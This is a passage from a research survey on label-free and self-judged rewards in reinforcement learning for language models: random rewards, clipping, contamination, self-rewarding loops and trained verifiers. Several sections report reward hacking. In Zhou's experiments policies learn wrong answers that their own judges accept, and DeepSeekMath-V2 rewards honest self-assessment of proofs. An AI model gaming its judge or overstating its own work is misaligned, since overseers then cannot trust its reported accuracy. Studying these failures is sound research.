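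Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the improvement, or about 14 of 23.5 points, came from problems on which the model switched from words to code. Forcing the model to open with a sentence announcing a Python solution raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training, but the same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, though the same trigger had ruined a policy in the arithmetic experiments described earlier.

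Code explains only part of these gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still gave its full gain on MATH-500. Some of the rest may come from reduced repetition, since Qwen2.5-Math tends to repeat itself and a reward for avoiding repetition also improved it.

### Clipping in the update rule

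A change of style explains what improved, but not why random rewards would favour it. The proposed cause is clipping, the cap that GRPO places on each update. GRPO samples a batch of responses and then usually makes several updates from it. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. For advantage $A$, the objective is

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

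with $\epsilon = 0.2$ in these experiments. A positive advantage stops having any effect once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, and a negative one stops once $\rho$ falls below 0.8. Under random rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel on average between those limits. Above 1.2 only the negative ones still act, so they push the probability down. Below 0.8 only the positive ones act, and they push it up.

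This pull towards the old value depends on how likely the token already was. The downward push begins when a token's probability reaches 1.2 times its old value, so a token that starts at 0.02 is pushed down once it reaches 0.024, but one that starts at 0.85 never is, because it would have to reach 1.02. Shao and colleagues conjecture that likely tokens therefore gain probability overall, and that this strengthens the model's existing habits.

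They tested this by removing clipping in three ways, and random rewards then gave no reliable improvement. Two of the ways changed the batch sizes, which also meant an eighth as many updates. In the third, they switched clipping off, and results varied widely with the random seed. Some of those runs still reached high accuracy, so a single run with random rewards is weak evidence in either direction.

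The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision makes clipping its main explanation. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action the starting policy preferred, while a standard policy-gradient method did not.

Other replies are less favourable. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping under random rewards makes the policy more confident, but find that lowering entropy alone is not enough to improve accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe a competing explanation based on the model's strength, in which the clipping bias is too small to act as a signal and some models outside the Qwen family also gain.

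*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the effect of random rewards also depends on the prompt. It trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy after 500 steps differed sharply between the two conditions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce.

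### Benchmark problems seen in pretraining

The model may also have seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and measured how often they reproduced the rest word for word:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
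| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, so it had very likely seen many of them before. Meaningless rewards also helped mainly on problems the models could have seen. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 for rewards based on true answers. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, the gains from meaningless rewards largely vanished, while true answers kept a clear advantage.

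To avoid contamination, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions and trained on 700 of them at a time. With accurate rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed its best of 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards produced unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed performance. They conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. They say clipping also contributes, because it favours high-probability tokens, and memorised answers are made up of such tokens.

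The arithmetic comparison changes more than the correctness of the reward. The answers are long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so the accurate reward gives partial credit:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the reference, and $\epsilon$ is now a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the reference is 8,586, an answer of 8,590 earns about 0.50. The random reward was 0 or 1. The model may also have no better solution style to switch to on random arithmetic. If so, random rewards would fail there even if memory played no part in the MATH-500 results.

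Shao and colleagues report some evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does not rely on recall alone. It stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, though it stopped writing code when they retold a problem as a different story. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its training problems do not overlap with Qwen's listed sources, but that would not rule out Qwen having memorised the test problems. The MATH-500 leak seems well established, but it is not clear how much of the 21.4 points it explains, and Gupta and Joshi still consider that question open.

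### Baselines measured too low

A reported gain also depends on the score given for the untrained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, the paper on training with one example, and three on confidence rewards. They compared each reported starting score with Qwen's official figures or with the standardised tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Most of the papers had substantially understated the untrained model's score. In several cases, the trained model scored below a properly measured untrained one. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the official figures come from prompts that include worked examples, but they argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed what a change of prompt achieves without training.

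The prompt tests in *Spurious Rewards* support them. With no training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored as follows on MATH-500:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen's default instructions | 49.4% |
| The label "Math Problem:" | 55.8% |
| Instructions from the *Sober Look* evaluation | 61.6% |
| Instructions from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project | 63.2% |
| A paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin | 68.8% |

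Training on random rewards brought the model to 70.8% under the default prompt, only 2.0 points above its score with the placeholder Latin prompt and no training. Training on true answers brought it to 78.5%, 9.7 points above the same baseline. Measured against that baseline, nearly all of the random-reward gain disappears, while about a third of the labelled gain remains. The comparison favours the Latin prompt, though, because discovering that it works requires the answer key, and other irrelevant prompts did not always help.

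The chat template, the fixed text that marks turns in a conversation, has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found that it sharply lowered the scores of Qwen base models, which had not learned to use it. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning therefore came from adapting to the template. Without the template, the model answered more of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly than it answered complete ones with Shao and colleagues' default prompt.

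### One problem, with and without its answer

If training mostly brings out existing ability, it may need very few labels. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied RLVR to a single problem with its reference answer. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same problem and raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 26.0 points, only 3.1 points less than with the full labelled collection.

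One label cannot contain that much mathematics, since an answer that is a whole number from 0 to 999 carries at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, of information. The choice of problem may carry more information. Wang and colleagues selected theirs deliberately and suggest that different models may need different problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) constructs a problem that combines several sciences, and reports better results across subjects than with naturally occurring single problems or even larger datasets.

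The result also depends on the training recipe and the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the replication reached 54.8%, while the checkpoint that Wang and colleagues released scored 71.2% in the same evaluation. The replication left out their entropy term, which may help the policy keep improving once every response to the training problem is correct and GRPO's own updates stop. Training on the single problem brought little or no gain on most models outside the Qwen family.

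Rahman and colleagues drew eight labelled problems at random within difficulty levels instead of hand-picking one. The table shows the gain in points on MATH-500 up to the step when the training reward was within 1% of its maximum.

| Model | Eight mathematics problems | Eight science problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.8 | 7.3 |

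For the Qwen models, training on science problems raised mathematics scores about as much as training on mathematics problems did. Training on eight graph puzzles raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.0 points, close to the 21.4 points the same model gained from random rewards in the other setup. At the same training step, runs with 2,048 mathematics problems scored no higher on MATH-500 and AMC than runs with eight. These early gains evidently depend little on the content of the labels. But with longer training, Llama needed at least 512 problems to generalise well.

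One-shot entropy minimisation (Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the unlabelled counterpart. It makes the policy more confident on a single problem without using its answer. Wu and colleagues cite it among the methods reported to give gains from very little unlabelled data, and Shao and colleagues list it among those whose conclusions rest mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chen et al. find that lower entropy is insufficient, which suggests that the method works only where the model is already more confident in good answers. The single-problem runs by He and colleagues, which used a similar reward, are consistent with this, as most left the model's greedy answer unchanged.

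Results from the labelled and unlabelled methods suggest that the label contributes little to the first large gain on a Qwen model. In the closest numerical comparison, training on one labelled problem gained 26.0 points, and training on the full collection with random rewards gained 21.4. Sampling error on 500 test problems could account for much of that difference, and the two runs trained on different problems. A direct test would be to train the same model on one problem, once with the labelled reward and once with random rewards, using the same prompt and number of updates. The label may matter more later in training, when an entropy reward can keep reinforcing a wrong answer.

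### Controls for a label-free claim

A claim that a label-free reward improves reasoning needs at least these five comparisons:

- A random-reward arm with the same clipping and several seeds. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines as a diagnostic. The random-reward run that Zhao and colleagues set against self-certainty is an example.
- A format-only arm, together with the untrained model under a good ordinary prompt. The marking program needs the same care. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code searches a response for a letter when a multiple-choice answer is not in the expected form.
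- Several model families, including some without heavy mathematical pretraining. Two sizes of Qwen share most of the habits that a meaningless reward can amplify.
- Tests that the model cannot have seen, either newly written or generated by a program. AIME 2025 meets this condition for the Qwen2.5 models, but it has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Difficulty matters too: Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, in *MATH-Beyond*, report that base models already solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 if they get 1,024 attempts.
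- A labelled arm with the same compute, problems and stopping rule. If a method such as TTRL samples 64 responses per question, the labelled run should have 64 to learn from as well. Both runs should then face new questions.

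## Does a model improve by judging its own answers?

Votes and confidence rewards are not a natural fit for requests such as "help me write to my landlord", where two good answers may have almost no sentences in common. A model can still give a written judgment of such an answer. If it is better at recognising good answers than at writing them, training on its own judgments should help, and might also make it a better judge in the next round.

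### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, turned this idea into a training loop. They started with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, and repeated four steps:

1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts, imitating eight examples.
2. The policy samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy scores each answer three times, and the average becomes the reward. The judging instructions award up to five points, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and ask for a short justification before the total.
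4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, unless they tie, and DPO trains the policy on the pairs.

Before the first round, Yuan and colleagues trained the model on 3,200 prompts with highly ranked human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They also trained it on 1,630 examples of judging, built from human rankings of several answers to each prompt. The rankings came without justifications or scores, so a fine-tuned model wrote those, and Yuan and colleagues kept the ones that agreed with the human ranking. The judge therefore learned from human labels before it gave its first reward. The researchers also used another outside model, Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts and help them decide when to stop training.

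The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests, with GPT-4 choosing the winner.

| Model | Training data added | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Human seed data | 9.94% |
| Round 2 | 3,964 self-judged pairs | 15.38% |
| Round 3 | 6,942 self-judged pairs | 20.44% |

In direct comparisons on other prompts, the round 2 model beat the round 1 model 55.5% of the time, lost 11.7%, and tied the rest. The round 3 model beat the round 2 model 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5%. Yuan and colleagues report that the model also got better at judging. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and they conclude that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to address the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps.

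### Why later rounds stall

If a judge prefers long answers, the winning answer in each pair tends to be longer, and the policy writes more with every round. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) counters this by treating close scores as equal. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest scores for a prompt. The chosen answer is the shortest one with a score of at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

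and the rejected answer is the longest one within the same distance of the bottom. If scores run from 2.0 to 4.5 and $\rho = 0.2$, any answer scoring 4.0 or more can be chosen, and any scoring 2.5 or less can be rejected. Over four rounds with this rule, average length grew by only about 3%.

Meta-Rewarding is mainly meant to improve the model's judging. The original loop trains only on pairs of answers, so judging improves only as a side effect. Meta-Rewarding adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares two verdicts on one answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers per prompt and eleven verdicts on each. The method takes the answer whose scores vary most, has the meta-judge compare its verdicts in pairs and in both orders, and converts the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. DPO then trains the model on pairs of best and worst verdicts as well as on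 pairs of answers. The meta-judge favours long verdicts too, so the method discards pairs in which the winning verdict is too long.

Both methods in this table use the length rule. The figures are AlpacaEval 2 win rates with a statistical correction for length.

| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.47% | 25.47% |
| 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% |
| 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% |
| 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% |
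| 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% |

Self-rewarding gained 4.5 points in the third round but only 0.6 in the fourth, when Meta-Rewarding gained another 4.0. The paper attributes the difference to training the judge. It also found that the self-rewarding judge agreed with human rankings less at the end of training than at the start.

The timing fits that explanation only loosely. The model trained on pairs of verdicts only in the first two rounds, and Meta-Rewarding's lead then shrank from 2.3 points to 0.6 in the third. Nearly all of its final advantage appeared in the fourth round, when the model trained on answers alone. A better judge could have chosen better answer pairs in that round, but each win rate was measured on 805 prompts and has a sampling error of up to about 1.7 points, so the comparison needs repeating. The starting model had also learned to judge from human-ranked examples, as in the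 original method.

Training pairs can also become less informative as the policy improves. A DPO step on a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ moves the parameters in the direction

$$w\,\bigl[\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\bigr]$$

where $w$ is a positive weight. When even the worst of four answers is decent, the two terms may largely cancel. The scores bunch together as well, so more prompts end in a tie and contribute nothing, like the GRPO groups in which every answer earns the same reward. Averaging several verdicts breaks some ties, but chance differences between verdicts then have more say in which answer wins. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, mention one remedy from earlier work, which separates the chosen and rejected answers in time.

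### When training changes the judge

In their own experiments, Zhu and colleagues examine what happens to the judge. They define self-reward fidelity as the agreement between the model's rewards and those of a trusted judge, measured on answers from the current policy. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the share that match. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 answers, it would be 840/1,000, or 84%. They used GPT-5 as the trusted judge.

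Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety prompts for three rounds, and the average score GPT-5 gave its answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. They then reversed some of the model's correct verdicts before training. Reversing 5% of them left a gain of 0.3 points, but reversing 15% lowered fidelity from 84.8% to 72.1% and caused a loss of 13.3 points.

A control with a frozen judge shows that most of the 13.3-point loss came from letting the judge change along with the policy. Both versions shared the first update, which accounts for only about 0.5 points. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed, but by only 0.1 when it stayed frozen. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to shared parameters, because an update meant to change the answers also changes the verdicts. The original loop relied on the same sharing to improve the judge, so sharing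 parameters can evidently make the judge better or worse.

The threshold varied with the model. Fidelity can also be misleading when most answers are good. If the verdicts are yes or no, a judge that approved every answer would have had a fidelity of 89.9% here, higher than the real judge's 84.8%, but its $J$ would be zero and it would provide no signal.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2026) describes a similar drift in rewards tied to the model's confidence. The model scores its confident mistakes too highly, and training then reinforces them. As this repeats, the reward's errors increasingly skew towards scoring answers too high.

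### A puzzle that is easy to check

Self-judging is more likely to work when an answer contains everything needed to check it. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With 4, 6, 25 and 50 and a target of 99, one solution is 50 + 25 + 4 × 6. Four different numbers allow 7,680 combinations of order, operators and brackets, but checking a proposed expression takes a single calculation.

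He and colleagues trained two pretrained Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 such puzzles. The policy wrote an expression and then judged it under separate instructions, and its yes-or-no verdict became the reward. Both models were much more accurate on new puzzles than when trained with an entropy reward. A scoring program, not used for the reward, tracked how often the verdicts were correct. Verdict accuracy dipped near step 200, which He and colleagues interpret as the policy trying to exploit the judge. It then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising.

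Reward accuracy just above 0.5 is weak evidence of learning, because random guessing would match a yes-or-no label half the time. The rise in the true reward is better evidence that the policy learned to solve puzzles. However, the runs lasted 500 to 600 steps, which may be too short to show a collapse, since some of the voting runs described earlier took about 1,000 steps to collapse.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. He and colleagues tried two versions with the 1.7-billion-parameter models. The pretrained model succeeded only with the stricter one, which rejects empty answers and answers containing words, and which forbids the judge to look for a solution of its own. The instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, rising from just over 60% accuracy to over 80%. For the pretrained model, choosing the right instructions again required a way to score the puzzles. (With Countdown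 the problem is artificial, since a few lines of code can check an expression perfectly.)

### When a wrong answer looks right

A judge can't tell from the number alone whether 18 is the correct answer to a word problem. It must solve the problem, follow any written reasoning, or rely on the answer's appearance. Zhou argues that a judge without a reference answer tends to rely on how the answer looks, and so scores plausibility instead of correctness. Training then leads the model to produce more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

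For a policy with accuracy $a$, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy follows from the two error rates:

$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)\,\rho^+ - a\,\rho^- \le 1 - a$$

The gap can therefore be as large as 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but only 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time. To study models with low accuracy, where the gap can be large, Zhou made Qwen3 models answer grade-school problems in a fixed format with their usual reasoning switched off. This lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 20.9%.

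In each of two rounds, the policy gave four answers to each of 128 questions and scored them itself. DPO then trained it on pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer to the same question. Zhou measured accuracy by comparing final answers with reference solutions on 1,319 test questions, and did not use those solutions for judging or training. The judge's pass rate rose by 22 points with no gain in accuracy, and the gap between the two reached 73.5 points. When Zhou used true answers to choose the pairs instead, the judge's overestimate did not grow, and accuracy rose by about three points. The inflation therefore came from the judge's reward, not from DPO itself.

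Other judges also accepted wrong answers as correct. Zhou had several models score the same policy's answers before and after training. The last column gives $J$, the difference between a judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. The figures come from the one of three runs with the smallest effect.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
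| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

The panel helps less than independent judges would, because the same answers tend to fool all its members. Zhou also trained a policy on the panel's unanimous verdict. The share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted then rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that wasn't used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

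This matters for the self-rewarding results above because GPT-4 measured those gains, also without reference answers. A policy that learned to score well with its own judge could have scored well with GPT-4 for the same reasons. Pleasing a reader is part of the task for everyday requests, so the win rates are still informative, but they can't distinguish more useful answers from more convincing ones.

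### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the policy's, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two match. If the judge's answer is independent, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false positive rate is at most its own error rate on those questions. The 4-billion-parameter judge solves 93% of them, so under that assumption its false positive rate is at most 7%.

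On 128 test questions, a judge told to recompute the answer and reject when unsure still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to write its own answer before giving a verdict, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could still see the policy's answer. Hiding the policy's answer gave a similar result on the full test set, where the judge accepted 97% of right answers. When this blind check supplied the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs.

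Zhou concludes that the decisive change is the judge's independence from the answer it sees, but extra computation probably explains part of the effect. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens. In later runs with a Gemma policy, the blind judge had reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048 tokens. The judge that committed first got 97% of its answers right, whereas the same model without its usual reasoning scored about 30% on those questions. That judge very likely worked through the problems, which the ordinary judge had little room to do. A fair test of independence would give both judges the same reasoning budget.

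The remedy also didn't make the policy more accurate. Training with true answers added only about three points in this setup, so the experiment couldn't have shown much improvement with any reward. It does show that the reward stayed reliable for two rounds. Because the judge produces the answer that the policy's answer is checked against, the approach has the same weakness as voting, and a mistake that judge and policy share still earns the reward. It also needs answers that a program can match. Countdown would be a poor fit, because a correct expression may look nothing like the judge's.

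A stronger model can supply the comparison instead. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, ask a teacher model for one answer per prompt. The smaller policy scores its own answers while seeing the teacher's answer, then subtracts the score it gives the teacher's answer from each. They report that this works better than imitating the teacher or using it as the judge. Their theorem guarantees that the training weights keep the order of the policy's scores, but not that the scores rank better answers higher. The method needs a new teacher answer for every prompt, so it is close to ordinary supervision with a model as the supervisor.

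### How far the failure generalises

The damage depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. With its usual reasoning restored, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 83.6% of a related problem set, and after training the judge overestimated its accuracy by only 8.6 points. The judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers, so the overestimate was small mainly because the model made few errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model began at 89.3% and the judge slightly underestimated its accuracy.

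The failure also does not always occur when accuracy is low. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, starting at 24.2% accuracy. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed flat, but the other two runs showed no inflation. A Llama policy with a stricter judge was less affected. Before training, that judge accepted 13% of its policy's wrong answers, compared with 65% for the Qwen model.

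Selection alone can produce a similar gap. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept the one its own judge rated highest. The judge's approval of the selected programs exceeded their true pass rate by 59 points, up from 20 points for a single program, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. Here the remedy of having the judge commit to a solution first worked only for judges that could do the task. It reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 59 to 64 points for the original judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

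In the same test, changing the judge's instructions could reverse the direction of its error. A Llama judge underestimated the selected programs by 11 points when told to be strict and overestimated the same programs by 72 points when told to be lenient.

The opposite results on Countdown and the word problems are understandable. The judge can check a Countdown answer using only the puzzle and the answer, and it was given a list of things to check. A bare number gives it much less to work with. Zhou's evidence is strongest for a policy that is usually wrong and a judge with little room to reason. It doesn't show how a judge with ample room to reason would do in a full training run on hard problems.

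### A reward with no criteria

The judges so far were told to reward either helpfulness or correctness. Zhong (2026) removed such instructions in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*. Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model from Alibaba, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, including questions on AI risk, its welfare and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model output a reward from 0 to 9. GRPO trained it on these rewards for 600 steps, with 16 answers per prompt.

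In 30 runs, Zhong told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself, then asked what reward it wanted. In another 30, Zhong asked only what reward the model would give its response. Zhong rewarded the rating only for being a valid number, so nothing directly trained the model to give higher ones.

All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one kind professed love for the universe, and another spoke as a Party loyalist. Others produced strings of hyphenated words or praised their own answers as complete and worth full marks. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but trained ones called themselves anything from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China". Zhong found most of them fairly consistent across questions.

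The way GRPO scales rewards may help explain the spread. Before training, the model gave a single number in 71 of 248 responses to the second question, and 42 of those numbers were 9. Suppose 15 answers in a group get a 9 and one gets an 8. The standard formula gives the 8 an advantage of −3.87 and each 9 an advantage of +0.26, the same as if the 8 had been a 0. Small chance differences in the ratings can therefore have large effects early in training, and the changed model then produces the later ratings. Random rewards can also push a policy in arbitrary directions, so different personas need not reflect different preferences about what to become.

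Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not test most of its design choices separately. Before training, the model always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering. After training, many models claimed feelings or consciousness, and a few claimed to suffer. But many also answered yes to almost any question, so Zhong also reports the results without those models. Zhong thinks a model of this size is unlikely to have moral standing, but adds that the subject is poorly understood.

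## Do trained verifiers and critics need labels to become reliable?

An untrained judge often accepts wrong answers that look right, as Zhou's experiments showed. One remedy is to train the judge on answers already labeled right or wrong. It can then score answers to new problems without a reference answer, so a limited number of labels might provide rewards for many more tasks. For this to work, the judge must stay accurate on new problems and on answers from a policy that keeps changing.

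### From a written check to a score

An older kind of learned judge, the scalar reward model, reads an answer and outputs one number through an extra layer of the network, without writing any reasoning. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, had a language model judge by predicting text instead. The model reads a problem $x$, a candidate answer $y$ and a question such as "Is the answer correct?". The score is the probability it gives to the token "Yes". In the full version, the model first writes a step-by-step check $v$ of the answer. Because one check can go wrong, it writes $K$ of them and averages the results:

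$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_k)$$

If three checks end with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 0.6.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues labeled sampled solutions as correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers. They had a larger model write checks of the solutions, kept the checks whose verdicts matched the labels, and trained a verifier to imitate them. Using the verifier to pick the best of many answers to grade-school math problems raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4%.

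A program can also supply the labels. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, study autoformalisation, in which a model translates a problem into formal logic for a solver such as Z3. A translation that replaces "greater than" with "less than" may still produce the same verdict from the solver as the correct one, so the verdict doesn't expose the mistake. For training, Z3 therefore ran a stricter test of whether a candidate and a reference translation each imply the other. The trained model needs no reference and answers at once, without written reasoning. Apart from a tiny constant in the denominator, its score is

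$$f(x,s) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

where $s$ is the candidate translation. Probabilities of 0.60 for "Yes" and 0.15 for "No" give a score of 0.8.

On 950 translations, the model reached an AUROC of 0.961, meaning it scored a random correct translation above a random incorrect one 96.1% of the time. Without the 298 items whose problem text also appeared in training, the AUROC was 0.955. Scoring translations by agreement among five samples gave 0.863. The training set had only 2,591 model-written translations and 732 deliberately corrupted ones, and including the corrupted ones raised the AUROC by just 0.005.

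The kind of label mattered more than how the score was read out. On an earlier test split, a judge that scored each step separately reached at most 0.827. Labels for whole translations raised this to 0.920 with an ordinary classification layer and to 0.983 when the probability of "Yes" was the score. Singh and colleagues use the score to choose between translations and to decide when to use more computation, which raised accuracy by 11.3 points in one system. Neither use tests what would happen if a policy were trained on the score.

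### Critics that write down the faults

A critic produces a list of faults, which a person or another model can check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They also compared critiques, and OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model for the critic. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported nonexistent bugs, but people working with it reported fewer of them than it did alone.

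What counts as a fault is less clear for general requests. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes principles for each request, then critiques the responses against them and scores each from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning, the judge received a reward of +1 if its scores picked out the response labelled as best, and −1 otherwise. The labels didn't cover the principles, but training favoured principles that led to the labelled choice.

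A single judgment averaged 69.9 across several tests of reward models. Adding up the scores from 32 judgments, each with its own principles, raised the average to 71.0, and discarding judgments that a second trained model rated unreliable raised it to 72.8. Training the second model also required labels showing which judgments were right.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 phased out its human markers

A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference, so a reward for proofs needs a judge that can follow the argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built such a judge in stages:

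1. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, and a DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
2. A verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. For an expert score $s$ and a prediction $s'$, its reward was $1-|s'-s|$, provided that its output had the right format.
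3. This reward still allowed the verifier to give a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. Experts therefore scored the verifier's reports too, and a second verifier learned from those scores to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Its rating then multiplied the first verifier's reward.
4. A prover trained on the verifier's scores. After each proof, it also wrote an assessment of its own work in the verifier's format.

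The second verifier's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. Part of this improvement is expected, because the first verifier was trained to get high ratings from the second.

The prover's reward combines the quality of the proof with the accuracy of the self-assessment. Let $s$ now be the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the score the prover gives itself, and $m$ the second verifier's rating of the self-assessment. For correctly formatted output, the reward is

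$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

With $m=1$, this gives:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The prover always gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and a still higher one for repairing it. But it counts as honest when it agrees with the verifier, so if both miss a flaw, the prover still gets the full reward.

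As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues automated the labelling by having the verifier examine each new proof many times. The second verifier then checked each report of a fault several times, and a report counted as valid if most of these checks confirmed it. If enough valid reports gave the lowest score the proof had received, that score became its label. If no report of a fault was valid, the label was 1. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them.

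Running an unreliable verifier repeatedly can produce better labels. If the verifier has a one-in-eight chance of detecting a flaw on each reading, 16 independent readings have an 88% chance of detecting it at least once. But if the verifier can never detect the flaw, more readings don't help, and the proof gets a label of 1.

The automatic procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Before that, experts scored proofs and fault reports, and people decided unclear cases. People also wrote the marking scheme and the competition problems, and checked that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment. Using a lot of computation per problem, the final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, with experts marking its proofs. How much the automatic labels contributed can't be determined from this score, because it measures the whole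 system.

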